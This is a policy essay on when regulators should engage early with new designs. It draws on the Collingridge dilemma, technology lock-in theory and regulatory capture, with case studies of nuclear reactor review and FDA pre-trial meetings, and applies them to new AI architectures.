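# When regulators should engage with new AI architectures: early review, lock-in and capture

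## Why timing is hard: the Collingridge dilemma and lock-in

A regulator is a public body with legal power over a product or industry, such as one that licenses reactors, approves medicines, supervises lenders or enforces an AI law. Regulators usually encounter a new design late, when a company files a formal application or the product is already on sale. Early engagement is contact between a regulator and a developer about a design before either of these happens. Nuclear, medical, financial and aviation authorities have tried some form of it, and governments are now writing it into AI law.

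An AI system's architecture is its basic arrangement: how its parts connect, how information flows through it, and whether it keeps learning after release. These features affect what an inspector can find out. The flow of information, for instance, determines whether a person can follow the system's work from outside, and a system that keeps learning drifts away from the version the inspector examined. Most language models since 2017 have used the transformer architecture. Developers keep altering it, recently with recurrent depth, in which a model runs some of its layers several times before writing its next word. Regulators must decide whether to look into such a change at once or wait for evidence of its effects, as they have had to with earlier technologies.

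### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge of Aston University set out the dilemma that bears his name in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in its life a technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. Once the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

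The information problem is easy to underrate because important effects look obvious in hindsight. In *When to Regulate AI*, the legal scholar Chesterman describes a British Royal Commission of 1906 that studied the risks of the motor car before cars were common. Its main worry was the dust cars threw up, but transport now produces about a quarter of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions.

China's rules on "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates or alters text, images, sound and video, are a more recent case. As face-swapping and voice-cloning apps spread, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two ministries published draft rules in January 2022 and issued the final version on 25 November 2022. One of the main duties was to label synthetic content. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. The rules covered generated text and dialogue, but their drafters were chiefly concerned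 with forgery. People used chatbots for homework, code and advice, which raised questions that labels could not settle, such as how accurate the answers must be. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on generative AI, and the final version took effect that August. The regulators had acted early on roughly the right technology but misjudged its main use. The mistake did little harm because they could add new rules within months.

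Collingridge himself recommended this kind of inexpensive correction, though many who cite the dilemma leave out his remedy. He put little trust in better forecasting and looked for ways to make mistakes affordable. He measured this by a decision's "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy if the decision turns out to be wrong. Where nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, so that abandoning them wastes less money. He also wanted technologies that are insensitive to error, meaning that people discover and repair a mistake quickly and its costs "make little difference to the final pay-off". A power system of many small plants meets this standard better than one of a few giant plants, though it loses some economies of scale.

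Collingridge's warning signs that a technology would be hard to change were long lead times, large units, heavy capital requirements and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, big irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. He also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Electricity planners fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they forecast high demand and build enough capacity to meet it. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, which seems to prove the planners right. Smaller-scale supply and energy saving are never properly tested.

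Genus and Stirling admire this programme but criticise its weakest points. Collingridge wanted the people whom a technology affects to have a say in it, even a veto, but he did not explain how to identify them beforehand or how they would stand up to large firms and ministries. His preference for small, reversible steps also fits badly with problems such as climate change, which seem to need large, fast ones. Genus and Stirling also report other critics' objection that he treated technology as something society steers from outside, when engineers, users and officials shape it together throughout its development. This matters for early engagement because a regulator who meets a developer early becomes one of the people shaping the design.

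The dilemma also rests on premises that may fail. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three, about time, knowledge and power. Roughly, a technology must have distinct early and late phases, knowledge must arrive mainly with use, and some actor must be able to exercise control. Early engagement bears on the knowledge premise, because the dilemma weakens if a regulator can learn something important about a design before it is widely used.

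### How a design becomes locked in

Lock-in occurs when a design stays in use because switching has become too costly, whether or not it is the best design. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) set out the standard model of lock-in, which assumes increasing returns, meaning that each adopter gains more from a technology as more people adopt it.

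Several things produce such returns. Engineers learn from use, as they did with supersonic aircraft, which improved quickly once there were flying hours to study. Scale lowers the cost of each unit. Compatible products accumulate around a popular design, much as a railway gains from using the same track gauge as its neighbours. Workers acquire skills specific to one design. Political interests add to these economic causes. Firms, officials and experts whose income or reputation depends on a design will defend it, and Collingridge thought experts in particular grew dogmatic about the technologies they served.

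Arthur illustrated the mechanism with a small table of payoffs for two competing technologies, A and B. Each adopter's gain depends on how many people have already chosen the same technology.

| Previous adoptions | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 20 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 34 |

The first adopter compares a payoff of 10 for A with 4 for B and takes A. The next compares slightly more than 10 with 4 and also takes A, as does everyone after that. Each person chooses sensibly, but the group ends up with the worse technology, because a hundred adoptions of B would have raised its payoff to 34, compared with 20 for A after the same number.

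The outcome in this table is predictable, but an earlier version of the theory shows how chance can decide it. In Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, equal numbers of two types of adopter, one preferring A and the other B, arrive in random order. If each type values its favourite 5 points above the rival, and every earlier adoption adds 1 point to a technology's payoff, adopters follow their own preference while the two technologies are close in numbers. Once A leads by 6, even those who prefer B do better with A, and all later adopters choose it. The lead changes like a running count of coin tosses, so one technology is certain to get 6 ahead eventually, after 36 adopters on average. Which one does so depends on the order in which adopters happen to arrive.

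Before one technology pulls ahead, a small intervention can decide which one wins. Afterwards, a small tax or subsidy won't change anyone's choice, because the leader's advantage is larger and keeps growing.

Lock-in may work differently with AI. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts Arthur's equation to people who hand work over to AI systems. Part of their payoff is the effort they save, and the quality of the output varies with the number of users. Quality may improve at first, then decline past some threshold as errors spread and people lose the ability to catch them. Each person still gains from delegating, so adoption continues while the collective result gets worse, and some users may no longer have the skill to notice. In Arthur's table, by contrast, technology A improves as more people adopt it.

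### Is harmful lock-in common?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis separate three situations that other writers often conflate. In the first, an early choice persists and does no harm, like a habit of parting one's hair on the left. In the second, people come to regret the choice, but nobody could have known better at the time. In the third, a better option was both knowable and feasible, and people still failed to take it. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are common, but argue that only the third is a market error somebody could have remedied, and that a case for intervention needs such an error. They find no convincing example of one in private markets.

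Liebowitz and Margolis dispute the assumptions behind Arthur's table. If early adopters can foresee that a hundred others will join them, they will see that B is better and choose it. If somebody owns B, through a patent, say, the owner can pay early adopters to accept the low initial payoff and recover the money later. In Arthur's table, a hundred adopters who each keep the payoff from when they joined gain 1,450 in total from A and 1,750 from B, so B's owner can afford larger inducements. The number of adoptions needed for B to be better depends on how the payoffs are read. If everybody's payoff rises as others join, B is better beyond thirty adoptions. If early adopters keep their low payoffs permanently, Liebowitz and Margolis put the crossing point at fifty, though adding up the columns gives a number closer to seventy.

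Arthur had acknowledged that nobody owns or prices the technologies in his 1983 model. His 1989 article also gives a partial answer on foresight. He found that rational expectations about later adopters can make lock-in worse, because people who expect technology A to win have one more reason to choose it.

The historical cases favour the critics more clearly. The usual examples of bad lock-in are the QWERTY keyboard and the VHS videocassette. In their encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* (1998), Liebowitz and Margolis trace most claims for the rival Dvorak keyboard to August Dvorak's own writings, and report that a Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak supervised the United States Navy study often cited in its favour. In video, an early lead did not lock in the market. Sony put its Betamax on sale in 1975 with one hour of recording, and had dominated the American market for almost two years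 when RCA brought out a four-hour VHS machine in 1977. By mid-1979 VHS was outselling Beta two to one in the United States, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had switched to it. Tests of picture quality found no consistent winner.

Spulber (2008), in *Unlocking Technology*, goes further and calls lock-in rare. In his account, it depends on network effects, the gains users get when others use the same good. He says these effects matter only in information, communications and some electronics industries, where firms have good reasons to make their products work together.

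These arguments apply only partly to AI regulation. AI falls within Spulber's exception, so his argument depends on firms' willingness to connect their systems. A larger problem is that the whole argument relies on buyers paying to replace bad designs. Someone who buys the wrong video recorder suffers personally and will pay for a better one, but buyers have no such motive when a design harms bystanders or makes a system harder for outsiders to check. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves limit their confidence to markets. They think poor arrangements may last a long time where nobody owns the alternatives and the parties cannot strike a bargain, as with many laws and public institutions. The same applies to regulation. A government that favours one design, as Washington did with the light-water reactor, can help to lock it in.

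Anyone who claims that the market has settled on an inferior architecture needs evidence, and such claims have a poor record. Showing that a change will be harder to make later than now, whichever architecture is best, takes much less evidence, and it is all that the case for early review requires.

### What hardens first in an AI system

The order follows roughly from lead times. Chips come first because manufacturers settle a chip's design years before the last model trains on it, and data centres have all four of Collingridge's warning signs. Software tools come next. Engineers tune the programs that translate a model into chip instructions, focusing on the operations everybody uses, so an unusual design runs slowly even if it is sound. The computer scientist Sara Hooker called this the hardware lottery in a 2020 essay of that name, which argues that research ideas often win because they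 suit the available chips and software, not because they are better. Suitable hardware for neural networks took decades to arrive. Trained staff follow the tools, since people learn on the systems that employers use.

Products built on a model are the last layer to become hard to change, and they make the most people dependent on it. A hospital that has fitted its records system around a model will resist losing the model, and so will the firm that sold the system. By that stage, there are political as well as economic interests in keeping the model.

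A developer can change the architecture between one model and the next without anyone's permission, provided the new design suits existing chips and tools. Recurrent depth runs on chips that companies already own, so hardware does little to slow its spread. Regulators can therefore intervene most easily between the first convincing research result and the first widely used product, and that interval can be short.

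### What an early look is worth

A small example shows when it is worth using that interval. Suppose a design has probability p of a serious flaw, and replacing it with a sound design costs 10 now and 60 after lock-in. A regulator who waits pays nothing if the design is sound and 60 if it is flawed, an average of 60p. A regulator who orders the change now, without knowing whether the design is flawed, always pays 10. Ordering the change now is cheaper on average when 60p is greater than 10, which means when p is greater than one in six.

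If a review costs 2 and finds half of all flaws, half of repairs come early and cost 10, and the other half come late and cost 60. The average repair costs 35, so the expected cost, including the review, is 2 + 35p. If the review finds only a quarter of flaws, the expected cost is 2 + 47.5p. The table gives the expected cost of each policy.

| Probability of a flaw | Wait | Act blind | Review that finds half | Review that finds a quarter |
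|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 10 | 3.75 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 10 | 5.5 | 6.75 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 11.5 |
| 0.4 | 24 | 10 | 16 | 21 |

At p = 0.2 the better review is the cheapest policy, at 9. The weaker one costs 11.5, more than acting blind. The two reviews have the same price and design, and differ only in what the regulator can see. At this value of p, a review has to catch more than 40 percent of flaws to beat acting blind. The better review is the best of the three policies when p is between 0.08 and about 0.23. The weaker one is best only in a narrow range around p = 1/6, where waiting and acting blind cost the same.

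The example leaves out false alarms. If the better review also rejected one in eight sound designs, its cost at p = 0.2 would rise from 9 to 10 and it would lose its advantage.

It also takes the late cost of 60 as given, whereas Collingridge's remedy was to lower it. If regulators cut it to 30, say by requiring developers to keep an older design in working order, waiting at p = 0.2 would cost 6, the same as the better review. Below 30, waiting would be the best policy. Collingridge would also have distrusted p. As Genus and Stirling explain, he held that a single probability hides ignorance in the cases where ignorance matters most. A regulator who shares that doubt has a further reason to lower the late cost, because doing so helps whatever p turns out to be.

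### Two models of adoption under uncertain harm

Economists have built fuller models of the choice between acting early and waiting, and two of the best known give opposite advice. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but might cause a disaster, and nobody knows at the start whether it will. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have adopted the technology cannot stop using it. In their main model, each year without a disaster makes it more likely that the technology is safe, however many firms have adopted it. The best policy is therefore to adopt slowly at first and speed up later. Faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly, because a disaster does more damage when the technology is more productive. Firms that ignore part of the social damage adopt too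 quickly, and a uniform rule for all sectors reduces this problem without fully correcting it.

*How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), by the University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans, instead assumes that regulators learn about harms from real use. They then learn nothing by delaying adoption, and can only respond to harms later. Gans concludes that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, especially if society can reverse it later.

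The disagreement comes from different assumptions about how regulators get evidence and whether they can undo mistakes. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, evidence arrives over time without the technology having to be used, and a mistake may be irreversible. In Gans's model, the regulator learns through use and can often reverse course. Neither set of assumptions holds for AI in general. A company may discover a weakness in its own laboratory with no customers involved, whereas the effect of chatbots on lonely teenagers can be seen only once those teenagers use them. Two regulators could therefore accept both models and still give opposite advice about two products.

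Review before release also lets regulators learn about a technology without waiting for years of use or mass adoption, but it is likely to miss rare harms. If a harm affects one user in a million, a supervised trial with 10,000 users has about a 1 percent chance of showing a case, so finding none is almost no evidence that the harm is absent. Wide release to 10 million users would produce about ten cases. Rare harms therefore fit Gans's account, in which regulators learn from adoption. Early review works best for flaws that an inspector can find in the design or trigger deliberately.

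### Instruments of early engagement, and capture

Regulators can engage early in several ways, which give them very different views of a design. In a pre-application meeting, a developer describes its plans and the regulator says what evidence it will want. In a joint project, the two study a technique before there is a product to approve. Through an innovation hub, a regulator explains to developers how existing rules apply, without testing products or relaxing rules. In a regulatory sandbox, selected firms test a product under the regulator's supervision, sometimes with some rules relaxed. In a no-action letter, a regulator states that it does not intend to take enforcement action over a described product. A regulator can also approve a change control plan in advance, which specifies which later changes to an AI device need no new application.

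In terms of the worked example, a regulator is likely to find a smaller share of flaws by holding conversations or reading documents than by testing the running system.

All of these instruments bring officials close to the firms they oversee, which raises the worry of regulatory capture. Capture happens when an industry, through its own efforts, bends regulation away from the public interest and towards itself. People often use the word for any decision that pleases a company. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, a historian of economic policy, proposed a stricter standard. Under this standard, anyone who alleges capture should state what the public interest required, in terms that evidence could overturn. They should then show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry sought this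 shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it.

Much of what looks like capture fails the test. A regulator who clears a flawed design because nobody could yet see the flaw has made the kind of mistake Collingridge expected. Relaxing a rule that served no purpose may please both the industry and the public. Industry action is usually the hardest element to prove, since companies and officials both have reasons to keep their dealings quiet.

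Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a new agency. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public still gains from it. Given this distinction, one bad decision doesn't prove that an agency is worthless.

Early engagement makes regulators especially vulnerable to weak capture, because the developer then holds nearly all the knowledge. Genus and Stirling give the example of Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings set a threshold for safe exposure that later proved wrong. Collingridge saw such cases as part of a general danger that a few experts come to dominate a field and funding goes to one side of the argument. An AI regulator faces the same danger when the only people who understand a new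 architecture work for the company that invented it. The regulator needs their help to find more than a small share of the architecture's flaws, but the more it relies on them, the harder it becomes to tell its own judgement from theirs.

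## Nuclear reactors: one design locked in, later designs reviewed on paper

Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry heat away from the fuel and to slow the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. In the 1950s engineers had several other options. Britain and France cooled their first power reactors with gas and slowed the neutrons with graphite. Canada chose heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and American laboratories also tried liquid sodium and molten salt. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas cooling looked more likely than light water to win out, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

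In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan applies the theory of lock-in to the industry's history. Cowan argues that light water reactors won because of a head start that had little to do with cheap electricity.

### How light water got ahead

Water-cooled reactors got their head start from the US Navy, which wanted a compact submarine reactor quickly. Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge, backed water cooling, and the USS Nautilus went to sea in January 1955 with a pressurised-water reactor built by Westinghouse. A second submarine, the Seawolf, had a sodium-cooled reactor, but the reactor leaked and the Navy replaced it with a water-cooled one.

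The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme, then asked Rickover's team to build a civilian power station. The team adapted a design it had begun for an aircraft carrier, and the plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, started up in 1957. The US government was competing with Britain and the Soviet Union for prestige, so it preferred a reactor that already worked to a better one ten years later.

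Subsidies widened the light-water reactor's lead. The AEC paid for research and supplied fuel on easy terms, and in 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability for accidents. Light-water reactors need enriched uranium, which the United States could make in plants built for its weapons programme. Gas-graphite and heavy-water reactors could run on natural uranium, which was much of their appeal to countries without enrichment plants. A 1958 agreement weakened that appeal by offering European buyers American loans and a secure supply of enriched fuel.

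In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of about $66 million, low enough to compete with coal. General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen plants on such terms and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them. Liebowitz and Margolis described this kind of inducement to early adopters, but here it came from the two firms with the most money and Navy experience, whether or not their technology was better. Utilities took the prices as a sign of what nuclear power cost and ordered about fifty more reactors in 1966 and 1967, mostly without a fixed price and before Oyster Creek started up in 1969.

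Each order trained more engineers and gave suppliers more practice with one design. France's state utility, Electricité de France (EDF), switched from gas-graphite reactors to light water in 1969. Britain stayed with gas cooling until the 1980s, and Canada has always used heavy water.

### What regulators could have known

The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975, when the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing. The AEC knew of the danger. A study it commissioned in 1957 estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people. But nobody had experience operating large reactors, or enough experience with the rival types to compare their safety.

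The jump in reactor size was easy to see. In 1963 every operating American plant produced less than 300 megawatts, and within four years utilities were ordering plants of about 1,000. In 1966 the AEC's safety advisers realised that in a reactor that large, a molten core might break through the containment, the steel and concrete shell around it. The AEC responded by relying more on emergency cooling. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency water escaped before reaching the mock core. By then dozens of large plants were running or under construction.

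If the AEC had not also been responsible for promoting nuclear power, it could have held back each increase in reactor size until reactors of the previous size had run for a few years. It could have done this without knowing which reactor was best or foreseeing any particular accident.

Fixing safety problems was expensive once plants were built. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, checking for air leaks with a candle, set fire to the foam around some cables. The fire disabled safety systems meant to back each other up, because their cables ran close together. In 1980 the NRC ordered plants to separate such cables, for example by twenty feet or a three-hour fire barrier. Moving a cable costs almost nothing while the plant is still a drawing, but can mean rebuilding rooms once it is finished, and the NRC ended up granting hundreds of exemptions.

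The energy analyst Charles Komanoff calculated in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) that the real cost of nuclear capacity rose 142 percent between plants completed in 1971 and those completed in 1978. He blamed much of the rise on new safety requirements, many of which applied to plants already under construction. The figure also includes the effects of poor management, so the rules added at most that much.

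### Was a better reactor lost?

Cowan treated light water as probably inferior to its rivals. *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) goes further and claims that light water blocked designs that were "both safer and more economical".

The record of rival designs gives this limited support. Britain ordered its first commercial advanced gas-cooled reactor, Dungeness B, in 1965, but it produced no power until 1983. A gas-cooled plant at Fort St Vrain in Colorado ran so poorly that its owner closed it in 1989, after about a decade. Canadian heavy-water reactors have worked well for half a century, but few other countries bought them.

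Defenders of the lock-in account can fairly reply that none of these designs had the same chance to improve as light water. Britain split its gas-cooled programme among competing consortia that built different versions, so one team's lessons were of little use to the next, while light-water firms built similar plants many times with public money. But if the rivals never matured, nobody knows how good they would have become. The evidence shows that light water took the lead for reasons unrelated to civilian power and became very hard to displace, though not that a better reactor was available.

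### Britain's review before the building site

After an energy review in 2006, British regulators created Generic Design Assessment (GDA), a way to examine a reactor design before anyone has chosen a site for it. A vendor can request this voluntary assessment, and ministers decide whether to allow it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) then examines safety and security, while the environmental agencies examine waste and discharges.

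The process now has three steps. First, the vendor and regulators agree on scope and schedule. Second, the regulators look for fundamental flaws that might rule the design out. Third, they examine the design in detail. A vendor can stop after the second step with a statement of the regulators' findings. If the design passes the third step, the vendor receives a Design Acceptance Confirmation from ONR and a matching statement from the environmental agencies.

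Inspectors mainly read and question documents. Rolls-Royce SMR, whose reactor is the furthest along of those now under review, agreed to submit more than 500 documents during the second step alone, World Nuclear News reported in *UK assessment of Rolls-Royce SMR design progresses*. Inspectors can challenge a calculation or ask for a test, but they usually have no finished plant to examine.

The vendor pays for the regulators' time. The public can follow much of the argument, since regulators publish reports on each step and the vendor must accept comments and questions from anyone. EDF and the French reactor builder Areva published their safety report, *PCSR* (2012), whose chapter on control systems went through five versions in four and a half years.

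Acceptance lasts ten years and does not authorise anybody to build. An operator still needs a site licence, planning consent and environmental permits. Ministers must separately decide that the reactor type's benefits outweigh the harm from its radiation, a step called "justification". *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), which the prime minister commissioned from the economist Fingleton, describes GDA's purpose as giving developers early confidence before they commit to a site. American design certification is more legally binding, because the NRC issues it as a regulation and so restricts its own freedom to reopen settled questions.

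### The EPR's control system

The EPR, a large pressurised-water reactor of French and German origin, entered GDA in 2007. Its electronics included control systems, which run the plant day to day, and safety systems, which shut it down when something goes wrong, including a failure of the control systems. The two should therefore be kept apart so that they cannot fail together.

British inspectors, then part of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), raised their objections with EDF and Areva at a meeting in January 2009. A follow-up letter in April, HSE's *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002* (2009), warned that the problem could prevent acceptance of the design. The EPR relied on two computer platforms that originally came from the same company and exchanged a lot of data. Less critical systems could send commands to the most critical ones,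 although normal British practice allowed messages only in the other direction. The control room also lacked manual controls and displays of the highest safety class.

The inspectors also objected to the arithmetic. EDF and Areva claimed that the main protection system would fail once in 100,000 demands and the backup once in 10,000. Multiplying these rates gives one joint failure in a billion demands, but this is valid only if the failures are independent. If a shared fault disabled the backup in one of every hundred failures of the main system, both would fail about once in ten million demands, 100 times the claimed rate. One in ten million was also the figure for Sizewell B, Britain's existing light-water plant, which backed up its computers with simpler hardware.

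On 2 November 2009 the British, French and Finnish regulators published the *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (ASN, 2009). According to the statement, the original design broke the independence principle, and the companies had agreed to change the design in all three countries.

For Britain, EDF and Areva made communication between systems one-way, from the more critical to the less critical. They added hard-wired controls of the highest safety class, raised the standard of important control systems, lowered their reliability claims and added a third safety system that used no computers. HSE closed the issue in November 2010 with some detailed work left to finish, World Nuclear News reported in *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator*. Final acceptance followed in December 2012.

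Finnish builders had poured the first concrete for their EPR in 2005 and French builders in 2007, so regulators in those countries were correcting plants already under construction. EDF did not commit to building Hinkley Point C, the first British EPR, until 2016.

Even so, the British change was expensive. Fingleton reports that each of the two reactors at Hinkley Point C needed 76 extra equipment cabinets. The added equipment and its cooling required two more floors in the buildings that house the safety systems. Designing the third system took more than a decade, and the changes added hundreds of millions to the project's cost. Although GDA came early in the British project, it came late in the reactor's development, when the reference design was already finished and a plant in Normandy was half built.

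Earlier contact had not prevented the problem. French and German experts had adopted guidelines for the next generation of reactors in October 2000, years before construction. HSE cited those guidelines as one of its sources for a normal limit on reliability claims of one failure in 10,000 demands. The claim for the EPR's main protection system was ten times stronger than that limit allowed, and it took a regulator with the power to withhold acceptance to get it reduced.

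Whether the third system was worth its price is still in dispute. Fingleton uses it to illustrate the cost of adapting a design to one country's expectations, since the French regulator accepted two systems. According to the 2009 statement, different national solutions would give equally high levels of safety, in which case the British addition added little. HSE argued that a hardware backup was plainly practicable because the Finnish EPR, Sizewell B and Westinghouse's AP1000 already had one. It also doubted that anyone could prove the reliability claimed for the computers alone.

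### How long the reviews take, and what they cost

Four designs have completed the full process. The completion dates come from ONR's *Active assessments*.

| Design | Began | Accepted | Approximate length | Result in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPR | 2007 | December 2012 | 5 years | Under construction at Hinkley Point and Sizewell |
| AP1000 | 2007 | March 2017 | 9½ years, with a pause of over two | None built |
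| UK ABWR | 2013 | December 2017 | Nearly 5 years | Hitachi dropped the project |
| UK HPR1000 | 2017 | February 2022 | 5 years | None built |

Three of the four reviews have so far led to no British power station. Some of the work was still useful, but a regulator that engages before anyone has committed to build should expect to spend years on products that are never built.

Vendors pay the regulators' fees and must also pay to produce the analysis that inspectors read. Rolls-Royce SMR raised £210 million from the government and £280 million from private investors, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That money paid for designing the reactor as well as for GDA, so it overstates the cost of the review. The review's schedule also slipped from 53 months to 57.

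### Small and advanced reactors in 2026

Rolls-Royce SMR's 470-megawatt reactor was due to finish its third step in December 2026, but other decisions came earlier. The environment secretary approved its justification in March 2026. *£1.1bn works package lined up as Wylfa nuclear plans gather pace* (Mansfield, 2026) reports that in April the state company Great British Energy – Nuclear signed a contract for design work on the first three units, planned for Wylfa in Wales. Major site preparation there should start in 2028, so the regulators can still require changes before any concrete is poured. But a major redesign would be awkward for the government, which has funded and selected the reactor.

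The reviews of two other small light-water reactors stopped after the second step, and the regulators issued statements on GE Vernova Hitachi's BWRX-300 in December 2025 and Holtec's SMR-300 in March 2026. As with the EPR, construction of a BWRX-300 had already begun abroad, in Canada, when the British regulators issued their statement.

Reactors that do not use light water are now entering GDA. TerraPower's sodium-cooled Natrium began the process in June 2026 (World Nuclear News, *TerraPower's Natrium reactor begins UK GDA process*). In September ministers told regulators to start assessing X-energy's gas-cooled Xe-100, which should take about three years (World Nuclear News, *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment*, 2026). On 3 December the government added a project to build up to twelve Xe-100s at Hartlepool to its list of credible schemes, long before the regulators could finish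 their assessment.

The government has accepted Fingleton's recommendations and plans to complete the reforms by the end of 2027. Bradstock reports in *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (2026) that the government also wants to cut design assessments to two years. That would have been tight for the EPR, since the main issue with its control system alone took 22 months to close after the January 2009 meeting.

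In the United States, a 2019 law required the NRC to write licensing rules for advanced reactors by the end of 2027, because the existing ones were designed for light-water reactors. The NRC published a proposal in October 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a much wider rewrite of the agency's rules, due by November 2026, with an 18-month limit on decisions about new reactors. The order also called for a faster route for designs that the defence or energy department had already tested. Such tests would give inspectors evidence from a running reactor, which a paper review lacks. They would also give designs with military or federal backing a head start, as the Navy's backing did for light-water reactors.

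### Do the fees buy influence?

ONR recovers about 95 percent of its costs from the companies it regulates, which could make it dependent on them. Yet in the EPR review, which the vendors were paying for, inspectors threatened to withhold acceptance and then obtained an expensive change. Vendors pay for inspectors' time whatever the verdict, and they cannot take the design to a rival British regulator.

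No design that reached the end of GDA has failed it, but this is weak evidence for or against capture because a vendor that expects trouble can withdraw before any formal refusal. Two of the four designs that entered in 2007 left within about a year. The acceptance record alone cannot meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

ONR's dependence on fees also limits what it can study. Fingleton notes that ONR can recover the cost of research, training and international work only if the work relates to technologies it already regulates. Its inspectors therefore have little money to study a new kind of reactor until a vendor proposes one, and by then the vendor knows far more than they do.

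The same arrangement favours established designs. A regulator that has spent twenty years on light water can review another light-water reactor more quickly, and a design with many buyers can spread the cost of review over more plants. A £100 million review adds £100 million to the cost of a one-off plant but only £5 million to each of twenty identical ones. Approval is therefore another source of increasing returns, like those in Arthur's model.

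All four designs with full British acceptance are light-water reactors, partly because vendors had those designs ready to sell. The Xe-100, which is gas-cooled, will be a fairer test of how British regulators handle other designs. The NRC has been in pre-application talks with X-energy since 2018, and the company expects British regulators to draw on American documents and safety analyses, which should spread the cost of review across two countries. But one of Fingleton's reforms would abolish the justification step only for new light-water reactors.

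## Drug approval: advice before trials and the aducanumab dispute

Drug regulators judge the results of trials in patients and can help plan those trials beforehand, whereas nuclear inspectors mostly judge documents about a reactor that nobody has built. Since 1987, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a regulation on meetings to plan trials, so early engagement has a longer record in drug regulation than in most fields, and researchers have measured some of its effects.

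Developers usually test a new drug in three stages. Phase 1 trials test safety and dosage. Phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works and for side effects. Phase 3 trials test the drug in larger groups, usually over one to four years, and supply most of the evidence for approval. The developer then submits an application, which the FDA normally reviews in ten months.

### Meetings before the application

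A developer can meet the FDA at several points before applying for approval. The table follows the guidance on formal meetings that the FDA (2026) finalised in August.

| Meeting | When | Typical questions | FDA's target after a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACT | Early laboratory work on a novel product | Which animal studies and manufacturing tests to run | 75 days |
| Pre-IND | Before asking permission to test in people | Whether the planned evidence will support a first human trial | 60 days |
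| End of phase 2 | Before the decisive trials | Which patients, doses, outcomes and statistics to use in phase 3 | 70 days |
| Pre-submission | Near the end of phase 3 | How to present the data, and which problems remain | 60 days |

IND stands for investigational new drug application, the request to begin human trials. An INTERACT meeting comes even earlier and is for products so unusual that no written guidance covers them, but the developer must already have chosen a specific product or a way of making one. Developers can raise questions that fit none of these categories at a "Type C" meeting, as Biogen did with aducanumab.

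The FDA recommends that developers ask no more than ten questions. It sends draft answers a few days before the meeting, and the two sides may cancel it if these are clear enough. If the meeting goes ahead, an FDA official chairs it, and the agency issues minutes within 30 days. The minutes are the official record, and a developer who disputes them can have the objection added.

The FDA negotiates these deadlines and its other service targets with the drug industry every five years, before Congress renews the fees that companies pay towards the cost of review. BIO (2025), the American biotechnology industry's trade association, describes how successive renewals changed the meetings. One set a 21-day deadline for answering many requests, another allowed written replies instead of a meeting, and the latest added the INTERACT meeting.

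Most of what the FDA tells developers is advice that it may later revise, but agreements reached at the end-of-phase-2 meeting are firmer. Under the federal regulation *§ 312.47 Meetings*, FDA staff record any agreement about the phase 3 trials in the minutes. The agency then presumes that trials run according to the agreement are good enough in objective and design to support approval, unless a significant scientific development requires otherwise. A developer who wants more certainty can submit a full trial plan for a "special protocol assessment". Once the FDA has agreed to the plan in writing, it can withdraw only on narrow grounds, such as a serious scientific problem that emerges after the trial has begun.

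Both kinds of agreement cover only the design of the trial, so the FDA can still refuse to approve the drug if a well-designed trial finds that it does nothing.

### Why the decisive trial is hard to change

The regulation recommends holding the end-of-phase-2 meeting before the developer commits major resources to particular phase 3 trials. One reason is the cost of phase 3, for which *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2022) cites a median of $671,000 for each extra month. At that rate, repeating a 33-month trial would cost about $22 million and delay the drug by almost three years.

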